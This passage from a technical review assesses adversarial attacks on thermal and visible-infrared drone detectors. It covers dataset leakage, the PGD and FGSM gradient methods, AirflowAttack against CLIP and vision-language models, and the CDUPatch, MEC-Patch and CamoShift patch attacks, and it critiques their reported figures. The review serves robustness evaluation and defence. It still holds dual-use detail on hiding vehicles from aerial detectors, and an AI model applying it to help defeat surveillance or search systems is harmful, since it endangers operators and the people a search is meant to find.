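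If the split was random, most test images have a similar image in the training set. An image from the middle of a video has two neighbours, each with a 70% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is about 91%. How similar the neighbours are depends on the drone's speed. At 100 m, where a frame covers 44 by 35 m, a drone flying at 5 m/s moves about 11 m between successive images, so they share roughly 70 to 75% of the ground. The drone would have to fly faster than 16 m/s to avoid any overlap, which is close to the 17 m/s limit of its normal flight mode.

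Such overlap raises clean accuracy, because the detector was trained on many of the parked cars in the test images. Its effect on an attack test is harder to predict. A patch optimised on the training images would be tested on some of the same cars, which would inflate its success rate. But a detector may be harder to fool in a scene that it has partly memorised.

*Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) added synthetic drones to HIT-UAV as a new class. A detector trained on the extended set reached 99.5% mAP on drones, compared with 42.9% for one trained on visible-light photographs of real drones. The study uses this difference to measure the gap between visible and thermal imaging. The difference probably overstates that gap, because the first detector also trained on synthetic drones made in the same way as those in the test, which can raise its score.

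HIT-UAV's file names contain no video number, but an evaluator could group the images by video using altitude, angle, time of day and runs of serial numbers, then compare the images to confirm the groups. A split by location would be safer, because the drone may have filmed the same car park at several heights. Some other datasets already separate their videos. According to Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, the test set of Anti-UAV300 shares no videos with the training and validation sets, although those two sets share some with each other.

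### How to run a robustness test on HIT-UAV

A brief search found no attack study on HIT-UAV published by October 2026, only papers that train, compare or extend detectors with it, though the search may have missed one. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on infrared aerial images, aimed at models that classify or describe whole scenes. It draws on five collections of captioned remote-sensing images. Su and colleagues selected the infrared ones by discarding files whose names or metadata indicated colour, so the remaining images may not all be thermal.

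A sound test on HIT-UAV would first fix the detector, including its weights, image resizing and confidence threshold. *YOLO-UIR* kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.05, a common setting for calculating mAP, whereas Long and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected only if the confidence was at least 0.5. Because the attack success rate depends on the threshold, an evaluator should use the one the operator would use.

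The results should then be broken down by altitude, camera angle and time of day. Eight altitudes, seven angles and two times of day make 112 combinations, or about five test images for each, which is too few. Grouping the altitudes into three bands and the angles into three, while still separating day from night, would leave an average of about 32 images per group. Results may differ between these groups because, as Suo and colleagues note, the ground is cooler at night and objects stand out better. A patch that hides part of a car by matching the road's brightness may therefore have less contrast to remove by day.

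Results for each group should also include the clean detection rate. If a detector misses most people from 130 m even without an attack, the attack success rate covers only the few it found, who are probably the easiest to detect. If an attack fails to hide them, that is only weak evidence that the detector is robust at that height.

The flight data also make a pasted patch more realistic. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* matched the viewing angle of each synthetic drone to the recorded camera angle, and a tester can do the same with a flat panel on a car roof. At an altitude of 100 m, a 1.2 m panel covers 18 by 18 pixels from directly overhead but only about 9 by 4 when the camera points 30 degrees below the horizon, because the panel is farther away and foreshortened. People are too small for a patch, so a test on them would have to perturb the whole image.

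Groups of real flights differ in more than altitude, because the team may have flown high over roads and low over playgrounds. Changing one thing at a time on the same images helps isolate its effect. Levy Birkental and colleagues did this by adding synthetic fog at ten levels of thickness to visible-light images of drones. Their detector lost most of its accuracy in light to moderate fog, which a single comparison of clear and foggy images would not have shown. The same design would work with a patch varied in size or contrast.

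A good control at every setting is the optimised patch cut into blocks and shuffled, which keeps its area, average brightness and range of grey levels. The control should be run on the same dataset as the attack, because results can differ between datasets. Long and colleagues' random patches hid 11.2% of vehicles from YOLOv3 on DroneVehicle but 19.2% on the team's own dataset.

The report should give separate counts for each class: objects found in the clean images, objects lost with the control, objects lost with the attack, and new false boxes. YOLOv4 found only 26 "other vehicles", so a single vehicle changes that class's success rate by almost four percentage points. Detections inside DontCare areas should not count as hits or false alarms. To estimate uncertainty, the tester should resample whole videos rather than single images.

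### What HIT-UAV leaves out

HIT-UAV's 8-bit images don't include raw temperatures, so a tester can't determine what temperature a physical patch would need to match a pasted one. Pasting also bypasses the camera's blur and contrast adjustment, as in any digital attack, and with HIT-UAV it bypasses the compression too.

The HIT-UAV images that Suo and colleagues published were all taken without rain, and the file names do not give cloud, wind or air temperature. The physics of emissivity patterns suggests comparing clear and overcast nights, but without cloud data, this dataset cannot be used for that comparison.

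The DJI camera also had a visible-light sensor, but HIT-UAV contains only the thermal images. It can't test a visible-infrared detector or show whether an attack works better in thermal or visible images.

HIT-UAV's images are also too far apart in time to test tracking. In the 2.1 seconds between images, a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 m, which is most of the width of the ground visible in a frame taken from an altitude of 100 m. An evaluator can measure how often a patch hides a car in separate images, but not whether the car stays hidden long enough for a tracker to lose it.

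All the images in HIT-UAV come from one model of camera. When Lenhard and colleagues tested models that detect drones in thermal images, the choice of training data affected performance more than the version or size of YOLO. A robustness result from HIT-UAV would need to be repeated on images from the camera an agency flies.

### Paired visible and infrared images from the air

DroneVehicle fills one of these gaps with 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared images of cars, trucks, buses, vans and freight cars, but it has no people. *IGIANet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six detectors trained separately on each kind of image. All six did better in infrared, by 1.5 to 8.3 points. The paper's own detector, which combines the two images, reached 80.9%, compared with 67.5% for the best infrared-only detector.

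Clean scores on DroneVehicle vary with how researchers prepare the dataset. The published split has 17,990 training, 1,469 validation and 8,980 test pairs. *YOLO-UIR* reports 71.1% on the infrared images but uses a new 70/10/20 split, so its score is not comparable with the 67.5%. Long and colleagues report more than 90% for all their detectors on the validation set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report scores near that level only for cars and buses, so Long and colleagues may have counted all vehicles as one class.

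The image size also needs checking, because *YOLO-UIR* gives it as 840 by 712 pixels and Chen, Zhang and colleagues give it as 650 by 512. A blank margin of 100 pixels on every side of a 640 by 512 image would explain the larger figure. If so, shrinking the image to 640 by 512, as in *YOLO-UIR*, makes each vehicle about a quarter smaller, whereas cropping the margin would leave its size unchanged.

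A more serious problem for patch tests is that the two images of a pair don't line up exactly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that the sensors have slightly different viewpoints and don't record at the same instant, although Huang and colleagues describe the pairs as strictly registered. If a tester pastes a patch at the same coordinates in both images, it may lie on the roof in one and partly on the road in the other, which could not happen with a real panel. The detector might then fail because the images are inconsistent. To avoid this, the tester should place the patch in each image using that image's own boxes.

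Long and colleagues criticise DroneVehicle because most of its vehicles are similar in size and stand in crowded scenes. To add variety, they collected MSDrone, which has more than 2,000 visible-infrared pairs at varying distances and angles. MSDrone is useful for that purpose, but the same team used it to train the detectors, optimise the patch and measure the attack. An independent team would need to repeat the measurements before the results could serve as a benchmark.

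VEDAI is a smaller set of 1,246 image pairs from suburban and rural areas, with nine categories that include aircraft and ships. Its infrared channel records near-infrared light, which is mostly reflected sunlight. It can't show whether a vehicle is warm, so an attack that succeeds on VEDAI's infrared images is not evidence about thermal cameras. The clean results are consistent with this lack of heat information. The four detectors that Chen, Zhang and colleagues list for each kind of image all did better on VEDAI's visible images, though some only slightly, which is the reverse of the pattern on DroneVehicle.

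### Datasets that answer other questions

| Dataset | View | Infrared material | Visible-light pairs | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-UAV | Down from a drone | 2,898 thermal images | No | People, cars, bicycles, other vehicles |
| DroneVehicle | Down from a drone | 28,439 thermal images | Yes | Five kinds of vehicle |
| MSDrone | Down from a drone | Over 2,000 images | Yes | Vehicles |
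| VEDAI | Down from the air | 1,246 near-infrared images | Yes | Nine categories |
| LLVIP | Ground level | 15,488 images | Yes | Pedestrians |
| M3FD | Street level | 4,200 images | Yes | People, four kinds of vehicle, lights |
| Anti-UAV300 | Up at a drone | 318 videos | Yes | Drones |

Attack papers often use LLVIP and M3FD, where people appear upright and large enough to show a head, torso and legs. A patch that works on someone's chest in LLVIP might not be visible to a drone overhead.

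The "UAV" in the names of the Anti-UAV datasets refers to the target, so an attack on these datasets would test whether a drone can escape detection. Most of their cameras point up at the drone from the ground, often against the sky. Lenhard and colleagues class three of the datasets (Anti-UAV, Anti-UAV410 and Anti-UAV600) as mid-wave rather than long-wave infrared, though they judged two of them only by how the images look.

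VisDrone's detection set contains only visible-light images, and Suo and colleagues list it as having no infrared. Long and colleagues nevertheless call it a visible-infrared dataset and report attack success rates on it for visible-infrared detectors. Huang and colleagues also list it as visible-infrared, following an earlier protocol. Neither the main text of Long and colleagues' paper nor the dataset description in Huang and colleagues' paper explains where the infrared images came from. The teams may have generated them from the colour images or used another dataset from the same researchers, such as DroneVehicle, since Pengfei Zhu and Qinghua Hu worked on both it and VisDrone.

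Long and colleagues also describe LLVIP as a source of "diverse vehicle objects", although its labels mark pedestrians. The teams' results on VisDrone, and Long and colleagues' results for vehicles in LLVIP, should not count as evidence about thermal detection until the teams explain which images and labels they used.

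## Experiments that alter the pixels of infrared images

An evaluator who has a detector's weights and some stored infrared images can calculate changes to those images that make the detector less accurate, without flying a drone. A gradient attack uses the gradient of the detector's loss, which measures the errors in its predicted boxes and labels. The attack changes each pixel's value in the direction that increases the loss, up to a fixed bound.

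### How a gradient attack changes a thermal pixel

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the image, L is the loss and ε is the bound. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each pixel changes by the full ε even if it has little effect on the loss.

A pixel on a person's shoulder might have a grey level of 120, with a bound of 8 on the change. If the gradient there is −0.002, darkening the pixel raises the loss, so the step sets the pixel to 112. In the earlier example, a person 10 °C warmer than the ground differed from it by about 128 grey levels. A change of 8 removes only a sixteenth of that contrast, so an operator would still see the person.

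The change to each pixel is tiny, but the effects add up over the frame. Suppose changing any one of the 327,680 pixels in a 640 by 512 image alters the loss by one millionth per grey level. Shifting every pixel by 8 levels in its harmful direction then raises the loss by about 2.6. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.005. Real networks are not this linear, but the example shows why random noise of similar size does much less harm.

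Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∂L/∂xₖ) )

where α is the step size and "clip" brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. With a step of 2, the shoulder pixel goes from 120 to 118, 116, 114 and 112. A fifth step would take it to 110, and clipping returns it to 112. If the gradient then changes sign because the surrounding pixels have changed, the pixel moves back up to 114. The one-step method can't make this correction.

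### Attacking the label or the box

A detector has separate losses for an object's class and its location. The classification loss is commonly −ln(p), where p is the detector's confidence in the correct label, so it rises from 0.1 to 2.3 as that confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The localisation loss measures how far the predicted box is from the true one. An attacker can raise either loss or alternate between them.

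Zhao and colleagues tried all three options, with ten steps and a bound of 8. The table gives the mAP, in percent, of an undefended YOLOv8 on three street-level datasets. The last column is a comparison with random noise.

| Dataset | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Alternating attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3FD | 81.6 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 51.7 |
| FLIR-ADAS | 68.7 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 45.6 |
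| KAIST | 74.9 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 50.4 |

The choice of loss made little difference to the score. The noise had a standard deviation of 6, presumably in grey levels, which would change a pixel by about 5 on average. The attacks were allowed somewhat larger changes, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer control would randomly raise or lower each pixel by 8.

Attacks that produce similar mAP scores can also cause different failures. A localisation attack may shift a box only slightly, but if the box's overlap with the true box falls below one half, mAP counts both a missed object and a false one. This happens when a box slides sideways by more than a third of its width, which is 22 pixels for a car 66 pixels long but only 2 pixels for a person 6 pixels wide. An operator would hardly notice a 2-pixel shift. Thermal images from a drone contain many people this small, so a localisation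 attack could greatly reduce mAP while leaving the search almost unaffected.

*InfraPatch* (2026), a study of patch attacks on models that interpret infrared images, notes that conclusions about robustness depend on whether the attack's objective tests the claimed property. For a search drone, the property that matters is whether the detector still produces a box for a person, so an evaluator should count vanished boxes separately from displaced ones.

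Model size may not predict resistance to these attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applied the one-step method, also with a bound of 8, to detectors for everyday colour photographs and found no correlation between the detectors' parameter counts and their scores under attack. If the same holds in infrared, which would need testing, a detector small enough to fit on a drone need not be more vulnerable than a large one.

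### Earlier infrared attacks and the problem of small targets

In *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that existing attacks on detectors worked poorly on small targets, made many unnecessary changes, and took a long time to compute.

In a rough calculation for HIT-UAV, nine cars seen from 100 m, each 66 by 26 pixels, cover less than 5% of the frame, so much of a whole-image perturbation could be wasted on background. Some of that background still influences the detector, because the network uses an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

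Dai and Jiang (2023), in *An Optimized Global Disturbance Adversarial Attack Method for Infrared Object Detection*, computed a separate perturbation for each image in a FLIR dataset to make Faster R-CNN mislabel an object or report one that wasn't there. A test that measures only missed people would not count objects reported where none exist.

### Limiting the attack to smooth patterns

An unrestricted gradient attack often produces fine, noise-like detail that a thermal camera could not record. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a study of physical patches, argues that heat diffusion and low sensor resolution favour smooth patterns, so a perturbation computed by an optimiser may be impossible to produce in a real scene.

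A frequency-limited attack restricts how quickly the perturbation may vary across the image. After each step, the attacker splits the perturbation into waves of different wavelengths, discards those outside a chosen band and recombines the rest. The attacker then clips the result to the bound, which can put back a little fine detail.

Camera blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones, so a perturbation's spatial frequency band affects how much of it survives. Suppose that blur mixes each pixel with its two neighbours in the proportions ¼, ½, ¼. Stripes one pixel wide that alternate between +8 and −8 grey levels cancel completely. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels keeps half its strength, and one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 96%. Two perturbations with the same bound that do equal damage when added to a stored image can therefore differ greatly in their effect when captured through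 a real lens.

An attack can also become too dependent on particular frequency patterns and then work less well on other models, according to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization*, which is not specific to infrared. An evaluator could run the same infrared attack with only broad waves, with only fine waves and with both, then compare the results before and after simulated blur. If the detector fails only when the fine waves are present, a physical attacker would have difficulty exploiting that weakness.

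### AirflowAttack

AirflowAttack, which Su and colleagues presented in July 2026, adds one fixed, deliberately smooth pattern to every image. The pattern starts from a synthetic field that resembles turbulent air, and the optimiser adjusts it through a coarse 32 by 32 grid, which is then enlarged and blurred. On a typical input of 224 by 224 pixels, each grid cell is 7 pixels wide, so the optimiser has little control over fine detail.

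The targets are CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. Given a list of scene names such as "harbour" and "farmland", a CLIP model picks the best match. Su and colleagues optimised the pattern on one surrogate model and applied it to that model and four others. The table gives the percentage of 9,720 test images whose predicted scene changed.

| Model | AirflowAttack | Strongest baseline |
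|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-CLIP-B32 (surrogate) | 54.2 | 39.5 (stripes) |
| GeoRSCLIP-B32 | 51.7 | 37.8 (stripes) |
| RemoteCLIP-B32 | 50.6 | 41.3 (stripes) |
| OpenCLIP-B32 | 47.9 | 38.3 (stripes) |
| OpenAI-CLIP-L14 | 38.3 | 36.9 (turbulence) |

The attack's mean success rate (ASR) is 48.5%, or 47.1% excluding the surrogate. The four baselines, which imitate turbulence, sensor stripes, hot and cold blocks, and sensor drift, have mean ASRs between 27.7% and 37.0%. But the attack transferred best to three models with the same type of image encoder as the surrogate. On the one model with a different type, it beats simulated turbulence by only 1.4 percentage points.

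This ASR counts any change in the model's first choice as a success, even a change from a wrong answer to the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction changes from "grey river" to "river", which would also count.

### Optimisation or the shape of air?

The baselines did not use gradients, so the comparison mixes the effect of the airflow shape with the effect of optimisation. Su and colleagues' tests on 416 validation images help separate the two. The airflow field without optimisation changed 38.5% of predictions on the surrogate, and the full attack changed 47.9%. The unoptimised pattern was already about as disruptive as stripes, and optimisation added about 9 percentage points.

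Removing the term that rewards resemblance to airflow left the rate at 48.0%. The shape may still matter, because the fixed airflow field remained part of the pattern, and the correlation with it fell only from 0.893 to 0.844. Comparisons with a freely optimised pattern and random noise of the same average size would have been more informative, but Su and colleagues deliberately restricted the baselines to imitations of infrared effects.

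The paper also gives conflicting settings. The main text gives a learning rate of 0.055 and a weight of 2 for the airflow term, while the appendix gives 0.095 and 1. The appendix lists 325 adjustable numbers, but a 32 by 32 grid plus one brightness value makes 1,025. Another team would need the code to repeat the result.

### Scene questions and object questions

Su and colleagues then applied the same pattern to six vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The table gives the percentage of scenes that each model named correctly.

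| Model | Clean | AirflowAttack | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2 | 21.8 | 20.9 (stripes) |
| InstructBLIP | 23.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 (turbulence) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 14.4 (turbulence) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 16.7 (turbulence) |
| GeoChat | 24.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 (turbulence) |
| H2RSVLM | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.8 (turbulence) |

InstructBLIP had the largest relative loss, 38.2%, falling from 23.7% to 14.6%. All six models were wrong about most scenes before the attack, and a baseline did more damage than AirflowAttack on three of the models.

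The number of test images is also uncertain. Su and colleagues report 1,000, but the unrounded accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL, 35.24%, is impossible with that number of images. Every scene score in their table is consistent with a total of 820. With 820 images, the drop in accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 no longer meets their strictest significance threshold under the same statistical test, though the larger drops for Qwen2.5-VL, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.6 still do.

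The attack had much less effect on questions about which objects were present, which are closer to what a drone's detector does. Scores on these questions changed significantly for only two of the six models, and neither change remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Su and colleagues suggest that object recognition relies on local, high-contrast structure that the pattern leaves intact. They say that AirflowAttack should not be taken as an attack on object detection.

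Qwen2.5-VL's score on questions about thermal cues rose from 86.6% to 94.4% under attack. The researchers think the model treated the airflow pattern as real evidence of heat. But all four baselines also raised the score to about 94%, so the effect doesn't depend on an airflow pattern.

In a separate test, Su and colleagues used another AI model to score how much Qwen2.5-VL's answers had deteriorated. AirflowAttack scored 18.0, behind turbulence (30.1), hot and cold blocks (23.2) and stripes (21.4). It ranked first only after they divided each score by the average change to the image.

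### How large the perturbation is

AirflowAttack may change a pixel by up to 100 of 255 grey levels, 12.5 times the bound in Zhao and colleagues' PGD attacks. In the reference run, the pattern changed pixels by about 3.4 levels on average and about 87.6 at most, so most of the image changed slightly and a few places changed a lot. The mean ASR on the validation images was 42.2% with a bound of 100 and 12.9% with a bound of 20.

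In a frame that spans 20 °C, the average change of 3.4 levels corresponds to about 0.3 °C and the peak change of 87.6 levels to almost 7 °C. Air between a drone and the ground could hardly produce changes this large. Burke and colleagues' figures imply that 100 m of air shifts an object's apparent temperature by about 2% of the difference between object and air. If a column of air that long warmed by 1 °C along its whole length, the ground behind it would appear only about 0.02 °C warmer. To produce the average change, neighbouring columns would have to differ by about 13 °C, and to produce the peak change, by more than 300 °C. In a scene that spans only 2 °C, these differences would be a tenth as large, but the one needed for the peak would still be implausible.

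Real turbulence mainly bends light on its way to the camera, which shifts and blurs parts of the image. Su and colleagues' turbulence baseline imitates this with displacements of up to 5.5 pixels, slight brightness changes and blur. It is the more realistic of the two patterns, and it changed 33.6% of predictions without optimisation.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has produced the pattern with physical heat sources, but suggest that doing so is feasible because the pattern has a correlation of 0.893 with airflow. That correlation is between the pattern and the synthetic field that the optimiser started from. It also doesn't measure strength, so scaling a 7 °C pattern down to 0.07 °C would leave it unchanged.

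The test images are another reason for caution. More than 8,000 of the 10,000 come from one general collection, RS5M, and Su and colleagues describe the selected images as "infrared-style". In the appendix, they say they kept only files with an explicit infrared marker. That rule is stricter than the one in the main text, but near-infrared images would still pass it. The results are therefore better evidence about models that interpret grey aerial images than about thermal cameras on drones.

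### What digital attacks can establish, and the access they need

White-box attacks on stored files measure how sensitive a detector is to small changes and let an evaluator compare detectors on identical images. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the bound, but an attack may fail simply because it was weak.

These experiments can't show whether altering the scene in front of the camera could produce the same change, because editing a saved image bypasses the camera's blur and contrast adjustment.

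An attacker needs the detector's weights to use PGD. A related model is enough for AirflowAttack, because its pattern is computed in advance. Both attacks require a way to alter the images between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised ground station or video link. PGD would have to finish its ten gradient calculations within a seventh of a second to keep up with HIT-UAV's frame rate, whereas a fixed pattern needs only one addition per pixel.

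Someone with that access would have simpler options, such as replaying old footage or deleting the detector's boxes, though a small perturbation might be harder for an operator to notice. The first protection against all of these attacks is to encrypt and authenticate the video link and control who can change the software that receives it.

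## Simulated patches on paired visible and infrared drone images

A patch attack doesn't require access to the drone's video, because the patch can in principle be on a car when the cameras record it. Three recent attacks, CDUPatch, MEC-Patch and CamoShift, use patches against detectors that combine visible and infrared images. Nearly all their published success rates come from digitally pasting patches into stored image pairs.

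### Why two bands are harder to fool than one

Combining visible and infrared images makes a detector more accurate even without an attack. In *Translation, Scale and Rotation*, Yuan, Wang and Wei (2022) trained the same detector design on different inputs from DroneVehicle. It reached an mAP of 62.3% on visible images, 65.5% on infrared images, and 68.6% when the network added the features from both.

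The effect of an attack depends partly on where the detector combines the images. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, distinguish four arrangements. In early fusion, the network receives both images as a single stack of channels. In mid-fusion, separate branches turn each image into features, which the network merges. Late fusion merges the branches' predictions. The fourth arrangement runs two independent detectors side by side. If the operator sees every box from either band, an attack hides a car only when the car goes undetected in both bands.

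The attacker must fool both cameras with one surface. A printed colour pattern optimised for visible light may have no useful shape in infrared, and a heat pattern may be invisible to an ordinary camera. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues designed clothing on which each spot has either a chosen colour or a chosen thermal appearance, so the two patterns must share the surface. In drone images they have few pixels to share, since a 1.2 m panel is only about 18 pixels wide from 100 m.

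Mid-fusion also gives the attacker a weakness to exploit that a single-band detector doesn't have. The network merges features from matching positions in the two images, so it can fail if a car appears at a different position in each.

### One set of colours for both images

CDUPatch links the visible and infrared bands by using the fact that different colours absorb different amounts of sunlight. Long and colleagues photographed printed colour gradients with a visible and an infrared camera at the same time. They used the paired images to train a small three-layer network that predicts a pixel's infrared grey level from its red, green and blue values.

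The optimiser then adjusts the colours of a single patch to lower the detection scores in both bands. At each step, it pastes the patch into the visible image and the predicted infrared version into the infrared image. It can optimise the colours this way because every operation has a gradient.

On DroneVehicle, the ASR ranged from 57.5% against YOLOv8 to 70.4% against YOLOv3, while random patches scored between 2.4% and 11.2%. An experiment on MSDrone suggests that the colour-to-infrared network contributed most. Averaged over the two bands, the ASR against YOLOv5 was 71.5% for the full method, about 58% without the additional training images and 31% without the network. The team doesn't say what it pasted into the infrared images when it left the network out.

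### What the CDUPatch success rate counts

YOLO and Faster R-CNN normally take one image, and the main text doesn't explain how Long and colleagues fed them two. They may have tested each band separately and averaged the results. On MSDrone, the headline rates of 71.5% for YOLOv5 and 65.2% for YOLOv8 are exactly the averages of the paper's separate rates for visible and infrared images.

The average ASR doesn't determine how many cars were hidden in both images. If the detector finds the same cars in both clean images and the average ASR is a, the share hidden in both is between 2a − 1 and a. For YOLOv3's average of 70.4%, that is 41% to 70% of the cars, and for YOLOv8's 57.5%, it is 15% to 57.5%. A system that shows boxes from either band would lose only these cars. A detector that merges features might lose more or fewer, which only a test on such a detector can determine.

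When Long and colleagues tested patches on detectors other than the one they had optimised against, the ASR ranged from 45.2% to 57.4%, with a mean of about 51%, compared with 64% in the white-box tests. The paper is inconsistent about which detector each patch was optimised against and which it was tested on, because the figures in the text for a YOLOv5 patch come from both a row and a column of the table, but this doesn't affect the range. A more important limit is that all four detectors were trained on the same two datasets, which also supplied the images for optimising the patch, so the results are evidence of transfer between network designs, not to an unfamiliar camera or place.

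A higher confidence threshold makes the attacker's task easier, because a smaller drop in confidence is enough to hide a car. Long and colleagues instead interpret the rise in ASR at higher thresholds as greater effectiveness under stricter conditions. With YOLOv5 on MSDrone, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 would keep 36.0% of the clean detections under attack instead of 24.4%, probably with more false alarms.

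### Searching for a pattern of emissivities

MEC-Patch uses surfaces of different emissivity instead of colours. Huang and colleagues divide a round or oval patch into cells, like a dartboard, and give each cell a surface from a library with known colours and emissivities. A choice between surfaces has no gradient, so they use an evolutionary search that starts with 60 random patches, then keeps the better ones and combines and alters them over 80 generations.

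The search scores each patch on how well it fools the detector, how closely its colours match the background and how small it is. It also gives more weight to scenes where the detector still finds the car. Under the published settings, with five scenes per generation and three placements in each, the search would test about 72,000 patched image pairs. It needs only the detector's outputs, so an attacker without the weights could in principle run it, although the agency operating the detector should notice tens of thousands of queries.

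The table gives the ASR in percent. The first three result columns are for DroneVehicle, and the last is for simulated scenes such as deserts, snowfields and cities at night.

| Detector | Random patch | CDUPatch | MEC-Patch | MEC-Patch, simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 56.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 8.8 | 66.7 | 77.7 | 59.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 2.4 | 57.5 | 81.7 | 58.5 |
| YOLOv11 | 1.9 | not reported | 73.7 | 53.5 |
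| Faster R-CNN | 8.3 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 55.5 |

MEC-Patch appears to beat CDUPatch on every detector they share, by 24 points on YOLOv8 but by only one on Faster R-CNN. But Huang and colleagues seem to have copied the older results instead of running the attacks again. Both papers report 48 figures for the same four baseline attacks, three datasets and four detectors, and all of them agree to the last decimal place. These include the results for random patches, which would be very unlikely to match exactly in a new experiment.

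These tests differ in at least two ways, which weakens the case for copying published figures. Long and colleagues compare the total number of detections with and without the patch. Huang and colleagues count a success when the detector fails to predict the correct category, so a car labelled as a truck could count as hidden. CDUPatch is limited to 30% of the vehicle, whereas MEC-Patch is limited to 30% of the bounding box, which can be much larger than the vehicle.

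Patch size strongly affects attack success. In the supplement to MEC-Patch, a patch covering 10% of the vehicle had little effect, one covering 30% exceeded an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% on all three datasets, and one covering 50% hid nearly every target in LLVIP. Each patch size therefore needs its own random control.

Huang and colleagues argue that the patches transfer well because they depend on material properties rather than one network's gradients. Their results are mixed. Patches transferred among the four older detectors, or from YOLOv11 to them, had an ASR of 49.4% to 62.7%. Patches optimised on the older detectors reached only 36.3% to 40.6% against YOLOv11, about half the white-box rate. Even if the search uses no gradients, it still selects patches by their effect on a particular detector.

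The attack also depends on the patch's position. Averaged over both bands, the ASR against YOLOv5 fell from 70.5% to about 25% when position was left out of the search. The team didn't test how much the ASR drops when a patch is slightly out of place, which would be useful to know before building one.

In the simulated scenes, MEC-Patch's ASR was 9 to 23 points lower than on DroneVehicle. Huang and colleagues emphasise that it stayed well above the 15.2% to 21.4% of UNIPatch, an earlier two-band attack. Every MEC-Patch rate is a multiple of 0.5%, while every rate for UNIPatch and random patches is a multiple of 0.2%. This suggests that MEC-Patch was tested on 200 cases and the others on 500, in which case they were not all tested on the same set of images.

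A larger concern is that the infrared patches are generated with the emission-only formula, which leaves out reflected sky radiation and so overstates the contrast. Neither the main paper nor the supplement reports a trial with a real object. The supplement says that small manufacturing errors won't matter because the attack depends on relative contrast, but gives no measurements to support this. It also lists flat patches as a limitation and proposes modelling curved surfaces in future.

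### Moving the car in one image

In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) describe CamoShift, which attacks the alignment between the visible and infrared images. They start with a patch that resembles rust, dried mud or another plausible surface, and use a network to predict how it looks in infrared. Software then cuts the car out of the infrared image, fills the gap with invented background and pastes the car back a short distance away, but leaves the car in the visible image where it was.

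The shift makes a mid-fusion detector merge a visible car with infrared road at one position, and visible road with an infrared car at another. A small network sets the direction and length of each object's shift. It is trained to lower the detector's confidence, reduce the agreement between the visible and infrared features, and flatten the merged response, with a penalty for large shifts.

Displacement between the visible and infrared images can make an attack seem more successful than it is. If a car 66 by 26 pixels moves 12 pixels sideways, its new box overlaps the old one by only 37%, so a detector that finds the car at its infrared position would seem to have missed it. Zhu, Ming and colleagues therefore introduce a "Strict-ASR", which counts a success only if the detector reports nothing at either position. For YOLOv8 on DroneVehicle, the conventional ASR was 93.7% and the strict one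 78.4%. An operator would still have seen the cars that make up the difference, about 15 in every 100, slightly out of place.

The next table lists clean mAP, Strict-ASR for three attacks, and mAP after CamoShift, all in percent. C2Former and COMO are detectors built to fuse visible and infrared features, and both include a way to correct misalignment.

| Dataset and detector | Clean mAP | Random patch | CDUPatch | CamoShift | mAP after CamoShift |
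|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle, YOLOv8 | 84.1 | 4.8 | 51.6 | 78.4 | 20.3 |
| DroneVehicle, C2Former | 91.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 | 87.0 | 19.4 |
| DroneVehicle, COMO | 88.1 | 3.3 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 21.8 |
| VEDAI, YOLOv8 | 88.9 | 17.6 | 49.3 | 67.7 | 27.5 |
| VEDAI, C2Former | 84.6 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 71.7 | 39.9 |
| VEDAI, COMO | 86.3 | 9.4 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Zhu, Ming and colleagues optimised all these attacks on COMO, so the results for the other two detectors show how well the attacks transfer. CamoShift still worked better against those two than against COMO. C2Former had the best clean score on DroneVehicle, but the attacks hid the most cars from it, another case where clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness.

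CamoShift had the highest Strict-ASR in every row, but its lead was sometimes small. HOTCOLD, an earlier infrared attack that the team adapted to both bands, reached 62.7% against COMO on DroneVehicle, 1.5 points below CamoShift. But the detector's mAP was 54.0% under HOTCOLD and 21.8% under CamoShift. Misplaced boxes may explain part of that gap, since they lower mAP without hiding a car.

The VEDAI rows use near-infrared rather than thermal images, and they show that the detectors depend on alignment in that kind of image too.

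This study also includes an independent test of the older attacks. On YOLOv8, CDUPatch scored 51.6% and UNIPatch 51.2%, whereas Long and colleagues had reported 57.5% and 33.7%. The new figures are for patches transferred from COMO, so they are not a direct replication, and CDUPatch still led by 15 points on COMO itself. But they suggest that CDUPatch's advantage depends on the detector and the test setup.

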